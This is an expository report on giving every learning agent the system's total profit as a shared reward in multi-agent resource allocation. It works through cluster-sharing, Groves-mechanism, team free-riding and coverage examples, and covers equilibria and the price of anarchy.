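# Rewarding every agent with the system's total profit: social welfare and proxy objectives in multi-agent resource allocation

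## The setting: agents that divide a resource and share one reward

Multi-agent resource allocation is the problem of dividing something limited, such as computing capacity, network bandwidth or a fleet of taxis, when several decision-makers each control part of the division and affect one another. Engineers often hand these decisions to programs that learn from a reward, a number that goes up when they do well. One common design gives every program the same reward, a score for the whole system, which in a commercial system is often total profit. Sharing the reward removes the incentive to gain at another program's expense, but total profit can be a poor proxy for what the designer cares about.

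### Agents, allocations and rewards

An agent is a decision-maker, usually a learning program, that chooses how much of a resource to use or where to send it. Engineers have considerable freedom in choosing what to treat as an agent. On a road network the natural choice is a vehicle, while in a data centre it may be a dispatcher that places incoming jobs on servers. Hoppe, Enders and colleagues (2023) study fleets of driverless taxis in *Global Rewards in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand*. They create a separate agent for every possible pairing of a vehicle with a customer request, so the number of agents changes from one time step to the next.

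Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, write the problem down in a form that covers many such cases. There are n agents and a set of resources. Agent i has a list of admissible choices, each of them a subset of the resources, and picks one, a_i. The choices together make up the allocation, a = (a_1, ..., a_n). Each resource r yields a value that depends on how many agents use it, and the score of the whole system is the sum of these values over the resources in use:

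$$G(a) = \sum_{r} G_r(|a|_r),$$

where |a|_r is the number of agents that chose r. Drivers on a road network fit the pattern. The roads are the resources, a choice is a route, and each road subtracts a delay that depends on how many drivers are on it. A good route for one driver may stop being good once the others have picked theirs.

The agents usually learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over the long run. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) starts from the field's standard premise that the reward expresses an agent's whole goal. Training therefore doesn't push the agent towards anything the designer leaves out of the reward.

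With many agents, each one typically observes only its own surroundings. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the usual model. At each step t the system is in some state s_t, every agent picks an action on the basis of its local observation, and the actions together, a_t, determine how the state changes and what single reward r(s_t, a_t) follows. Training aims to maximise

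$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the expected sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The reward r carries no index for the agent: all of them, whether there are five or fifteen hundred, receive the same number. The review *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Job Scheduling and Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (2025) calls this the cooperative setting, as opposed to competitive and mixed ones. The standard textbook, by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses the more literal term "common-reward games". "Cooperative" describes the reward here. It does not mean that the agents communicate, or that they have any disposition to help one another.

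### Reward, system total and intended welfare

It is easy to run three different quantities together. An agent's reward, R_i, is the number that its learning algorithm receives. The system total, G, is the number that the designer computes for the whole system, usually total profit, and from which rewards are made. The intended welfare, W, is what the designer actually wants to be high, counting everyone who matters, including customers, people whom the system turns away, and bystanders. (Notation varies between authors: Paccagnan and colleagues use the letter W for the system total.)

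The designer chooses how R_i relates to G. Under an own-profit reward, each agent receives only the profit it makes. Under a shared-total reward, each agent receives G, or a fixed positive share of G plus a constant. Two agents might each receive half of G, for instance, since halving G does not change which allocation maximizes it. The designer can also pick any G, but whether a higher G raises W, leaving people better off, depends on facts about the world and not on the reward scheme.

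Profit, social welfare and reward can differ widely, even in a small model of an electricity market. Song, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *A two-level load-utility balancing model for multi-source smart grids*, simulate 50 households, one power supplier and a dispatch centre that sets prices. Each kind of participant has its own reward, so this is not a shared-total scheme. The households' reward is the benefit they get from electricity minus their bills, and the supplier's is its revenue minus generation costs and a carbon tax. Song and colleagues define social welfare as the households' welfare plus the supplier's profit. The bills cancel in that sum because the supplier receives what the households pay, so if it charged more for the same electricity, its profit would rise but social welfare would not change. The dispatch centre's reward is social welfare minus the gap between the two sides,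 with further penalties for problems such as a mismatch of supply and demand. Even the social welfare figure is just a candidate for W, because it includes effects on people outside the market only through the carbon tax.

### Two services on one cluster

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Two online services share a computing cluster. Service 1 uses x_1 units of capacity and service 2 uses x_2. Load slows everything down, and slow responses earn less, so each unit in use earns 12 minus the total use. If total use reaches 12, the cluster jams and nobody earns anything. Leaving running costs aside, service i makes a profit of

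$$x_i\,(12 - x_1 - x_2),$$

and the system total is the sum of the two profits,

$$G = (x_1 + x_2)(12 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The example is a scaled-up, two-player version of a bandwidth-sharing game from the course slides *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory*. In the original game, the link has capacity 1 and any number of players can join.

G depends only on how much the services use between them:

| Total use | Earnings per unit | Total profit G |
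|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 5 | 35 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |

The best total is 36, at a total use of 6. (With X for total use, the slope of X(12 − X) is 12 − 2X, which is zero at X = 6.) G doesn't depend on how the services split those six units. A split of 3 and 3 gives 36, and so does a split of 6 and 0, which leaves one service with nothing.

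Suppose each service's reward is its own profit. If service 2 uses 4 units, service 1 makes x_1(8 − x_1), which is 15 with 3 units, 16 with 4 and 15 with 5, so its best choice is 4. By symmetry, service 2's best choice is also 4 when service 1 uses 4. In general, service 1's best reply to x_2 is (12 − x_2)/2, and the only pair of quantities that are best replies to each other is 4 and 4. Total use is then 8, so each unit earns 12 − 8 = 4, each service makes 4 × 4 = 16, and total profit is 32.

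Game theorists call this pair of choices a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own choice. In symbols, with a_{-i} for the choices of everyone except agent i, an allocation a is a Nash equilibrium if

$$R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge R_i(a_i', a_{-i})$$

for every agent i and every alternative a_i' open to it. The lecture notes *Equilibria and algorithms* offer a handy way to think about it: if the agents announced their choices to each other, none would have a reason to switch.

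An equilibrium can be a bad outcome, even for the agents in it. The notes use the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose between keeping quiet and informing on the other. If both keep quiet, they get 3 each, and if both inform, they get 1 each. If only one informs, the informer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each suspect gets more by informing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium in definite choices is for both to inform. Their total is then 2, whereas it would be 6 if both kept quiet.

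The two services face a milder version of the same problem. Each would make 18 if both stayed at 3 units, which is more than the 16 they end up with. But if they start there, service 1's best reply is to take 4.5 units, which raises its profit by 2.25 to 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Service 2's profit drops from 18 to 13.5, although it has changed nothing. The system's total profit falls by 2.25, but service 1's reward includes none of that loss. Service 2 then replies with 3.75 units, service 1 with 4.125 and service 2 with 3.9375, and both approach 4 units. Paccagnan and colleagues give this kind of process as the reason for studying equilibria, since known learning algorithms can bring a group of agents to one using only the information each agent has.

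The loss is only 4 out of 36 because there are two services, and it grows as more are added. In the general solution from the slides, scaled to this example, n services each use 12/(n + 1) units, for a total profit of 144n/(n + 1)². That total is 27 with three services, 20 with five and 11 with eleven, while the best achievable total stays at 36.

Under a shared-total reward, service 1 would lower its own reward by moving from 3 units to 4.5, because G would fall from 36 to 33.75. G includes only the services' profits, so we can't tell from the example whether their customers would also be better off when G is 36.

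### Where designers use a shared total, and why

In packet routing, Mao and colleagues give every router in a network the same reward, 1 minus the utilisation of the busiest link, so all the routers score higher when the load on that link falls. In vehicle dispatch, Hoppe and colleagues build the agents' rewards from the fleet operator's total profit, the fares from accepted requests minus the running costs of all vehicle movements. In electricity and cloud computing, Yang and Liu train up to 1,500 agents on one common reward. Generators adjust their output to meet demand cheaply in one task, and job dispatchers try to cut delays and energy use in the other. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025) covers a wider range of applications, in telecommunications, energy, distributed computing, transport and manufacturing. As the routing case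 shows, G does not have to be money, but it does have to be a single number that someone can calculate.

The system's total profit is an appealing reward in large part because it can be calculated. A taxi operator knows its fares and fuel costs, so Hoppe and colleagues can replay recorded New York taxi requests in a simulator and calculate the profit of any dispatching policy. It would be much harder for them to measure how much a rejected request mattered to the customer. The total does not have to be mathematically convenient. In *Teal*, a system that routes traffic between data centres, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2022) treat each traffic demand as an agent and want the agents to maximise the total flow that the network can carry. Total flow is awkward for ordinary gradient-based training because links drop traffic that exceeds their capacity, but reinforcement learning can use it directly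 as the reward.

Mao and colleagues also argue on principle that a reward should reflect the goal and leave open how to reach it. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was rewarded for winning the game and not for capturing stones, since a program rewarded for captures might learn to take stones and lose. By this standard, a shared total is better than separate targets for each agent. It is less clear that total profit itself meets the standard, since profit is arguably a means for an operator that wants to serve a city well.

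Rewarding each agent for its own results has also fallen short. Hoppe and colleagues compare their method with an earlier algorithm of the same design that rewards each agent with the profit of its own trip, and they report gains of up to 2% on average across test dates and up to 6% on single dates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving every agent the total profit, because the agents in the new method learn from an estimate of their own contribution to that total, and the version for large fleets mixes in individual rewards during training.

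The other big attraction is that no central controller has to choose every action. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If 100 taxis each choose among five nearby orders, there are about 10^70 combinations. For this reason, Sun, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Order Dispatch for Urban Crowd Sensing with For-Hire Vehicles*, rule out a single decision-maker for a city's ride-hailing fleet and give each vehicle its own policy. Paccagnan and colleagues also note that distance, privacy and the quantity of information can each stop a central controller from gathering what it needs.

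Network operators typically recompute their routes about every five minutes. On a network of 1,739 nodes, a conventional solver needed 5.5 hours to find the best allocation for one set of demands, while Teal took about one second. Teal also satisfied 6 to 32% more demand than three approximate methods that run faster than the solver, partly because those methods left outdated routes in place while they were still computing. In Yang and Liu's cloud task, the trained dispatchers act without a central scheduler. With 200 or more agents, they slightly outperform a standard rule that checks the state of every server before placing a job. Their training used a signal from an engineering model as well as the common reward.

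Calling these systems "decentralised" can overstate how independent the agents are. Teal's agents all run inside one traffic controller with a view of the whole network, and in the taxi system a central matching step ensures that no two vehicles go to the same customer. Using many agents lets the designer break a huge decision into many small ones, and the shared reward coordinates them. During training, a simulator can combine all the agents' choices, compute G and return it to every agent. After training, each agent works from its own inputs.

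Nearly all of these results are measurements of G or of something close to it, such as profit, satisfied demand or delay. Sun and colleagues are a partial exception, because their vehicles are also meant to collect data, such as air quality readings, from every part of the city. Fares draw the vehicles towards stations and business districts and away from poorer neighbourhoods. The designers could see in advance that revenue alone would be the wrong total for this platform, so they gave the fleet two team rewards, one for revenue and one for coverage, and let the platform set the balance.

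For any system of this kind, we need to find out whether rewarding the agents with a shared total makes them raise G and, separately, whether raising G raises W.

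## Why rewarding every agent with the total removes conflicts between them

Rewarding every agent with the total gives each one a reason to raise G if two premises hold. First, each agent acts to maximise its own reward. Second, when an agent changes its action and all the others keep theirs the same, its reward rises if and only if G rises.

If both hold, an agent can never gain by lowering G. It also follows that every allocation that maximises G is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the allocation a* gives the highest possible G, and agent i considers switching to some other action a_i'. No allocation beats the best one, so

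$$G(a_i', a^*_{-i}) \le G(a^*).$$

The switch doesn't raise G, so it doesn't raise R_i. Since this is true of every agent, none has a reason to switch.

A shared-total reward satisfies the second premise by construction. An own-profit reward violates it in the cluster example, where service 1's move from 3 units to 4.5 raised its profit but lowered G. The converse of the argument does not hold, because agents with a shared total can get stuck at an equilibrium where G is below its maximum if only a simultaneous change by several of them would improve it.

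### The two services with a shared total

Under own-profit rewards, service 1's best reply to x_2 was (12 − x_2)/2, and the services ended up at 4 units each. Now let service 1's reward be G, which peaks at a total use of 6. For any x_2 up to 6, its best reply is therefore

$$x_1 = 6 - x_2.$$

The two replies differ because of a single term. If service 1 adds a little capacity, its own profit changes at the rate 12 − 2x_1 − x_2. The extra load also slows service 2, so each of service 2's x_2 units earns less, and service 2 loses at the rate x_2. This loss is an externality, a cost that falls on someone whose interests are not in the actor's reward. G includes both profits, so it changes at the rate

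$$(12 - 2x_1 - x_2) - x_2 = 12 - 2x_1 - 2x_2.$$

At 4 units each, the own-profit rate is zero, so a service rewarded with its own profit stops there. The rate for G is −4, so a service rewarded with the shared total cuts back. If service 2 stays at 4 units, service 1 goes down to 2. Service 1's profit falls from 16 to 12, but service 2's rises from 16 to 24, so G rises from 32 to 36.

Rewarding every service with the total profit brings a larger gain when there are more services. Each service's best reply is to top up what the others use to 6 units, so there is an equilibrium with a total profit of 36 whether there are two services or eleven. If each is rewarded with only its own profit, eleven services make a total of 11. Any split of the 6 units works under the shared reward, so the services still have to settle on one.

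### What "aligned with G" means

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, turned the second premise into a formal definition. They were working at NASA on systems of many learning programs with little central control, and they wanted to know which rewards would make such a system do well as a whole. An agent's reward is aligned with G if, for any two actions a_i and a_i' and any fixed actions of the others,

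$$\operatorname{sgn}[R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i', a_{-i})] = \operatorname{sgn}[G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i', a_{-i})],$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Wolpert and Tumer's word for a system in which this holds for every agent is "factored". They define R_i and G over the system's whole history, so the comparison takes in all the later consequences of an action.

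They also prove which rewards qualify. R_i is aligned if and only if we can write it as

$$R_i = \Phi_i(a_{-i},\, G),$$

where Φ_i is some function that increases with G. A shared total is the simplest case. The theorem also lets a designer add to G any term that depends only on what the other agents do, and the difference rewards discussed later in the report make use of that freedom.

Because the definition compares only signs, it is useful even for learners that are far from perfect. Suppose 80% of an agent's available actions would have brought it no more reward than the one it took. If its reward is aligned, those same actions would have produced no higher G. A better learner therefore produces a higher G, as long as the other agents' behaviour stays fixed.

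An aligned agent can still reduce another agent's own profit. If both services use 2 units, G is 32 and each makes 16. When service 1 goes up to 4 units, G rises to 36, but service 2's profit drops to 12. Wolpert and Tumer note that when an aligned agent improves its own reward, the side effects can't lower G but can be arbitrarily bad for other agents. Rewarding both agents with G removes the conflict between their rewards, but if separate businesses own the services, those businesses still have conflicting interests.

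Rewards can add up to G without being aligned, as we saw with the two services' own profits. A change that raises every agent's reward must also raise G, but no agent can choose a change for everyone.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a road example in which the problem is especially stark. Two routes connect a pair of towns. Each route has a narrow road, where each driver's cost is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide road, where the cost is 50 plus the number of drivers. One route starts with its narrow road, and the other ends with its narrow road. With six drivers split evenly, each driver's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83. A shortcut is then built that joins the two narrow roads and bypasses both wide ones. Each driver's cost on the shortcut is 10 plus the number of drivers on it.

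The first driver to switch from the route that starts with a narrow road lowers their own cost by 2, to 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. The two drivers left on the old route save 1 each because their wide road is emptier. But the three drivers on the other route now share their narrow road with a fourth car, which raises each driver's cost by 10. The total cost rises from 498 to 524. At the equilibrium, with two drivers on each of the three paths, each driver's cost is 92, so the new road has made every driver worse off. If each driver's reward were minus the total cost, nobody would make the first switch, because it would lower their reward by 26.

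Similarly, a reward based only on the current total may not be aligned with the long-run total. Wolpert and Tumer point out that even routers that minimise the cost of all the traffic now in the network can do badly on average over time, because present routing affects the cost of later traffic.

### Teams, and how to pay people to act like one

Economists studied shared objectives long before anyone used them to train programs. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) started from a deliberately simple kind of organisation, the team, and he and Roy Radner later built a theory around it. Radner (2018) defines a team as a set of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Agents that are all rewarded with the system's total profit are very close to such a team. In *Incentive-Based Decentralization*,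 Pratt and Zeckhauser observe that a team's members have an automatic incentive to cooperate. The remaining questions are what each member should tell the others and how it should act on what it knows.

Team theory assumes a common interest. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) asked how the head of an organisation could create one among employees who care only about their pay. In his model, each employee i follows a strategy β_i, a set of rules for what to observe, report and decide. These strategies and chance events together determine the organisation's payoff, written here as G. Groves assumes that there is a best joint strategy β*, and that each employee's part in it is the only best choice when everyone else plays theirs. He calls a pay structure "optimal" if it makes β* a Nash equilibrium in which any employee who deviates alone loses pay.

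The paid-worker structure is the most familiar arrangement. An employee who does the right job gets a wage, and one who doesn't gets nothing:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \beta_i = \beta_i^*, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Nobody's pay depends on a colleague's mistakes. However, the head has to know what every employee did and should have done. Groves considers this unreasonable in a complex organisation, especially where the head relies on the employees for information.

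The profit-sharing structure pays each employee a fixed amount plus a positive share of the payoff:

$$R_i = \alpha_i G + A_i.$$

This is a shared-total reward. The head needs to know only G, not who did what or what the best decisions would have been. But the head then can't tell good work from bad, and one employee's poor choice lowers everyone's pay.

Groves's third structure applies to what he calls a conglomerate. Each unit makes its own profit v_i, and the units affect each other only through a central decision, such as how the head divides the budget. Each manager sees local conditions that the head doesn't, and sends the head a message about them. The head acts on these messages, so a manager who is paid only v_i may gain by lying. For example, exaggerating the unit's prospects may get it more money at the other units' expense.

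His remedy is to add a payment that depends on how well the head expects the others to do:

$$R_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{E}[v_j \mid \text{messages}] - A_i,$$

where the head works out the expectation on the assumption that everyone is following the best joint strategy, and A_i is a constant. Groves named this the "own profit" structure, which is confusing here because it is very different from the plain own-profit reward that led the two services to overuse the cluster. A plain own-profit reward stops at v_i. Groves's version also includes the others' expected profits, so if a manager's false message diverts resources from the other units, the manager's pay reflects the expected loss to them. When the others follow the best strategy, a manager's average reward under this structure is the average of G minus a constant, and this is how Groves proves that honest reports and good decisions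 form an equilibrium. The proof needs the units' local conditions to be statistically independent.

Unlike profit sharing, this structure protects managers from their colleagues' bad decisions, though not from their bad messages. Groves stresses that the head needs no information beyond the messages already received and doesn't have to know how accurate they are. In *Theodore Groves*, a set of slides on Groves's paper, Hansen (2009) fairly objects that the head must still know the optimal strategies and how to calculate everyone's expected profit from them. With profit sharing, the head can skip that calculation and wait until the actual profits are reported.

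### Dividing a resource, and paying for it

Groves's worked example is a resource allocation problem. A resource manager divides an uncertain supply K among n enterprises. Each enterprise's output depends on its allocation K_i and its own decision L_i, through a formula whose coefficients only that enterprise observes. G is a weighted sum of the outputs.

One good procedure is for everyone to report what they observe, which for each enterprise is its full list of coefficients. Groves shows that exchanging prices and demands leads to an equally good allocation. The resource manager announces a price that depends on the supply, and each enterprise replies with one number, the amount of the resource it would buy at that price to maximise its profit. The resource manager then makes the allocation. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had proposed procedures like this for socialist economies.

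The enterprises still need a reason to answer honestly, and the own-profit structure provides one. Groves reads the payment it adds as a charge for the resource. Write C_i for that payment, which may be negative. Then

$$p_i = -\frac{C_i}{K_i}$$

is the price per unit that enterprise i pays. Unlike ordinary market prices, these are usually different for each enterprise, and so are the rules for calculating them. Groves compares this to a monopolist who charges each customer a different price. One rule works for everyone only in special cases, such as when the enterprises are identical.

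### Telling the truth whatever the others do

Groves proved in 1973 that a manager does best by reporting truthfully if the other managers do too. *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) describes a scheme under which a manager does best by reporting truthfully no matter what the others report. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

A variation on the two-service example shows how profit sharing differs from the Groves scheme. Suppose a head has 6 units of capacity to divide, and a service that gets k units earns k(b_i − k). Only service i knows b_i, and both values are 12. The head asks each service to report its value, then picks the split that maximises total profit according to the reports. Service 1 therefore gets 3 units plus a quarter of its report minus service 2's report, that is, 3 + (report 1 − report 2)/4. The table lists service 1's reward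 in four cases. Profit sharing gives it the true total profit, and the Groves scheme gives it its own true profit plus the profit that service 2's report implies for service 2.

| Service 2 reports | Service 1 reports | Units for 1 and 2 | Plain own profit | Profit sharing | Groves scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (true) | 12 (true) | 3 and 3 | 27 | 54 | 54 |
| 12 (true) | 16 | 4 and 2 | 32 | 52 | 52 |
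| 16 | 12 (true) | 2 and 4 | 20 | 52 | 68 |
| 16 | 16 | 3 and 3 | 27 | 54 | 66 |

When each service is rewarded with its own profit, service 1 gains by exaggerating whether or not service 2 does. Under profit sharing, service 1 should be honest if service 2 is honest, but if service 2 exaggerates, service 1 should exaggerate too, to restore the even split. Under the Groves scheme, service 1 does better by being honest in both cases.

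The head picks the split with the highest reported total. Under the Groves scheme, service 1's reward is its own true profit plus service 2's reported profit. If service 1 reports truthfully, the head maximises that reward, so no false report can improve on it. Under profit sharing, service 1's reward is the true total, which the head maximises only if service 2 also reports truthfully. Holmstrom (1979) gives the general form of the payment as the others' reported benefits plus any amount that depends only on the others' reports. That extra amount can't affect what a manager should report.

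Groves and Loeb use this freedom to make the scheme look like a sensible performance measure. A division whose message changes nothing gets credit for its own profit. If its message changes the head's decision, the head subtracts the reported effect on the other divisions. Suppose service 2 would otherwise have had all 6 units, worth 36 to it. If service 1 reports honestly, each service makes 27. Service 2 has lost 9, so service 1 scores 27 − 9 = 18. If service 1 reports 16 instead, it makes 32 but service 2 loses another 7, so service 1 scores 32 − 16 = 16. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari describe the Groves mechanism as a reward equal to an agent's marginal contribution to G.

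Profit sharing is therefore less certain to produce honest reports. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes note in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* that truth-telling is an equilibrium under profit sharing but may not be the only one. In the table, any pair of equal reports is also an equilibrium, such as two reports of 16. These lies do no harm because the head still divides the capacity evenly, but they would mislead a head who also used the reports to decide how much capacity to buy.

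For learning programs, the distinction matters mainly when they send reports or bids that a central step uses. If the programs act directly and the designer can compute the true G afterwards, they have no report to falsify.

### When partners have to split the total

So far the agents have cared only about their reward, but people also care about how hard they work. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found that this gives each member of a group that shares its revenue an incentive to free-ride on the others.

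Suppose each of a firm's four partners chooses an effort e, which adds e to the firm's revenue but causes the partner fatigue and lost time worth e²/2. A partner who received all the revenue from their own effort would maximise e − e²/2 by choosing e = 1. Each partner would then add 1 and lose 0.5, for a total surplus of 4 − 2 = 2.

If the four partners split the revenue equally, a partner who adds e gets back only e/4. Each partner then chooses e to maximise e/4 − e²/2, which gives e = 0.25. Revenue is 1, the four costs come to 4 × 0.03125 = 0.125, and the surplus is 0.875. Larger partnerships lose a larger share of the possible surplus. With n equal partners, each puts in 1/n of the best effort, so the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n), which is always below 1, while the possible surplus is n/2. A hundred partners could produce a surplus of 50 but would produce only 0.995.

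When nobody can observe individual effort, no rule that pays the agents exactly the revenue in total makes the best efforts an equilibrium. This is Holmstrom's theorem, which Border (2004) states and proves in full in *Moral hazard in teams*.

Suppose all four partners in the example work at e = 1, and one of them cuts back to 0.9. Revenue falls by 0.1, and the shirker saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095 in effort. To deter this, the rule must cut the shirker's pay by at least 0.095. But only the fall in revenue is visible, and any of the four could have caused it. The rule therefore has to cut everybody's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.38 altogether. It can't, because the partners must share out all the revenue, so their total pay falls by only 0.1.

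The solution is to let some of the money leave the group. In the scheme Border describes, each partner gets a fixed sum if revenue reaches its best level, and nothing otherwise. With a target of 4 and a payment of 0.9 each, a partner who works fully nets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while one who slacks gets no pay. An outsider keeps the remaining 0.4 of revenue, or all of it if the partners miss the target. Holmstrom argues that this is an important role for an owner who doesn't do the work, and that it gives firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships.

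Another solution is to pay each partner the entire revenue minus a fee of 3. At full effort, each gets 4 − 3 = 1, and the payments add up to the revenue. If revenue drops by 0.1, each partner loses the full 0.1, and an outsider collects the revenue left over after the partners are paid. This is Groves's profit-sharing formula with α_i = 1 and A_i = −3.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that contracts that break the budget do not generally bring out the best efforts when team members dislike risk.

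### Rewards for programs, and private costs

Holmstrom's theorem is consistent with Groves's earlier result that any positive share of G is enough, because Groves assumes that employees have no private costs. Employees who care only about pay rank their options in the same order whether they receive a quarter of G or all of it. Groves admits that caring only about pay is a strong assumption, since it implies that a manager will go to any trouble for an extra penny.

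Most learning programs satisfy this condition far better than people do. A training reward is only a number, so a designer can give each of a thousand programs the full total without paying out any money. Groves had made the same point about employees, whose compensation doesn't have to add up to any particular fraction of the payoff if it is only an indicator of success. Wolpert and Tumer note that the designer of such a system chooses the agents' goals outright. A regulator, by contrast, has to add incentives to goals that people already have.

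The partnership problem returns if a program receives only a share of the total and its reward also includes a private cost, meaning a cost of its own activity alone. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 1 to run, and the designer charges each service for the units it uses. The total after running costs is highest at 5.5 units, where it is 30.25. If each service's reward is the full G minus its own running costs, total use settles at 5.5 units. If there are ten services and each receives a tenth of G, less all of its own running costs, they settle at 1 unit between them, for a total of 10 after costs. They use too little because each service bears the whole cost of a unit it adds but gets only a tenth of the benefit.

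Designers do add private costs to an agent's reward, for example to discourage it from using energy or moving unnecessarily. The taxi system that mixes individual rewards into its training for large fleets also departs from exact alignment, in the hope of faster learning. One fix is to include every private cost in G, so that it counts equally in every agent's reward. The other is to give each agent all of G rather than a fraction, so that its private cost has the right weight relative to G.

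Private costs can also give agents a reason to misreport. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* adds effort to the problem of dividing capital within a firm, and finds that honest reporting is generally no longer an equilibrium under profit sharing. A manager may misreport to change the division's allocation and so have less work to do afterwards. A reinterpreted Groves scheme still makes honesty a dominant strategy, at least when there is no uncertainty.

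The argument is therefore sound for programs that maximise a full share of G and have no private costs. But its conclusion concerns only G, and its premises don't involve W. If a designer mistakenly rewarded every service with minus the total profit, the rewards would be perfectly aligned with that quantity, and jamming the cluster would be an equilibrium. Even with the correct sign, customers may gain or lose. When the two services switch from own-profit rewards to the shared total, their combined use falls from 8 units to 6, so responses get faster but the cluster does less work.

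## How agents with the same reward can still settle on a poor allocation

Suppose the designer always prefers a higher total profit, G, and every agent's reward is G. Each best allocation is then an equilibrium, but the agents may still fail to agree on which one to aim for, get stuck at a worse equilibrium, or lack the information they need to coordinate.

### Miscoordination on the shared cluster

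When both services are rewarded with the shared total, each one's best reply is to use whatever brings their combined use to 6 units. If each expects the other to use nothing, both take 6. Total use reaches 12, the cluster jams and G is 0. Each service has the right goal and chooses the best action given what it expects, but both expectations are wrong.

Seeing the result doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each service now assumes that the other will stay at 6 units. Both drop to 0, G is 0 again, and in the next round both go back to 6. If they start from 4 units each, they keep alternating between 2 and 4, and G is 32 every time, although 36 is available. Taking turns solves the problem. From 6 units each, service 1 drops to 0, G rises to 36, and service 2 has no reason to change.

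Game theorists call this a problem of equilibrium selection. A split of 3 and 3 earns the same reward as a split of 5 and 1, so the services need another way to choose between them, such as a fixed order of moves or a rule that everyone takes an equal share. The equal-share rule works only if each service knows how many others there are.

A jam can be an equilibrium. If both services ask for all 12 units, neither can clear the jam by cutting its own use, so neither gains by changing its request. The equilibrium is fragile because a service also loses nothing by cutting its use, and once one does, the other can raise total profit. Under own-profit rewards, this pair of requests is also an equilibrium, alongside 4 and 4.

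### An equilibrium that takes two moves to leave

Some bad equilibria are harder to escape. In a coverage problem, agents such as sensors or patrols choose which sites to cover, and each covered site adds its value to G once, however many agents cover it. Suppose agent 1 can cover site A or site B, each worth 1, and agent 2 can cover site A or site C, which is worth 0.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | G |
|---|---|---|
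| A | C | 1 |
| B | C | 1 |
| A | A | 1 |
| B | A | 2 |

Suppose agent 1 is on A and agent 2 is on C. If agent 1 moves to B, it gains one site and gives up another. If agent 2 moves to A, it adds nothing, since agent 1 already covers A. Neither agent can raise G by moving alone, so this allocation is an equilibrium, though it yields half the best total. If both agents move at once, G rises to 2.

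An agent willing to make moves that leave G unchanged might still drift out of this equilibrium. *The Power of Local Search* (Filmus and Ward, 2012) gives an almost identical example in which that can't happen. Suppose C is worth 0.01, and A is worth an extra 0.01 when agent 1 covers it. The bad equilibrium now gives 1.02, and either agent moving alone lowers G to 1.01, although the best total is still 2. The paper adds that a sensible starting rule doesn't help. If the agents begin with the most valuable single choice, agent 1 on A, and then add the best remaining one, they reach this same equilibrium.

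### How bad an equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy measures the damage. It is the total at the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable total:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\min_{a \in \text{equilibria}} G(a)}{\max_{a} G(a)}.$$

The price of anarchy, which is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal welfare, is 1/2 in the coverage example. On the cluster it is 0 because of the jam. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, and is always 1 when every agent is rewarded with the total. For a class of problems, both ratios refer to the worst case in the class.

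When every agent's reward is the shared total G, three conditions guarantee that every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) attributes this result to Vetta, who showed it in 2002. The conditions are that G is never negative, that it never falls when an agent does something extra, and that it has diminishing returns, meaning an extra action adds no more to G when other agents are already doing more. Coverage meets all three, but the cluster fails the second because extra use can lower total profit.

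The proof compares an equilibrium a with a best allocation a*. Imagine that every agent could carry out its part of a* on top of what it already does. The total would then be at least G(a*), because the extra actions can't hurt. The question is how much the additions could be worth. By diminishing returns, agent i's addition is worth no more than it would be if i first dropped its current action. Agent i doesn't want to switch, so that amount is in turn no more than its current action contributes. Writing ∅ for doing nothing,

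$$G(a^*) - G(a) \le \sum_i \left[G(a_i^*, a_{-i}) - G(\varnothing, a_{-i})\right] \le \sum_i \left[G(a) - G(\varnothing, a_{-i})\right] \le G(a).$$

The last step uses diminishing returns again, which imply that the agents' separate contributions can't add up to more than the whole. So G(a*) is at most 2G(a). The coverage example reaches this limit exactly, so no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

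Vetta's theorem concerns agents whose rewards add up to no more than G, but when n agents each receive G, their rewards add up to nG. This difference is harmless because, as Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) note in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, rewarding each agent with its marginal contribution, G(a) − G(∅, a_{-i}), produces the same equilibria as rewarding it with G.

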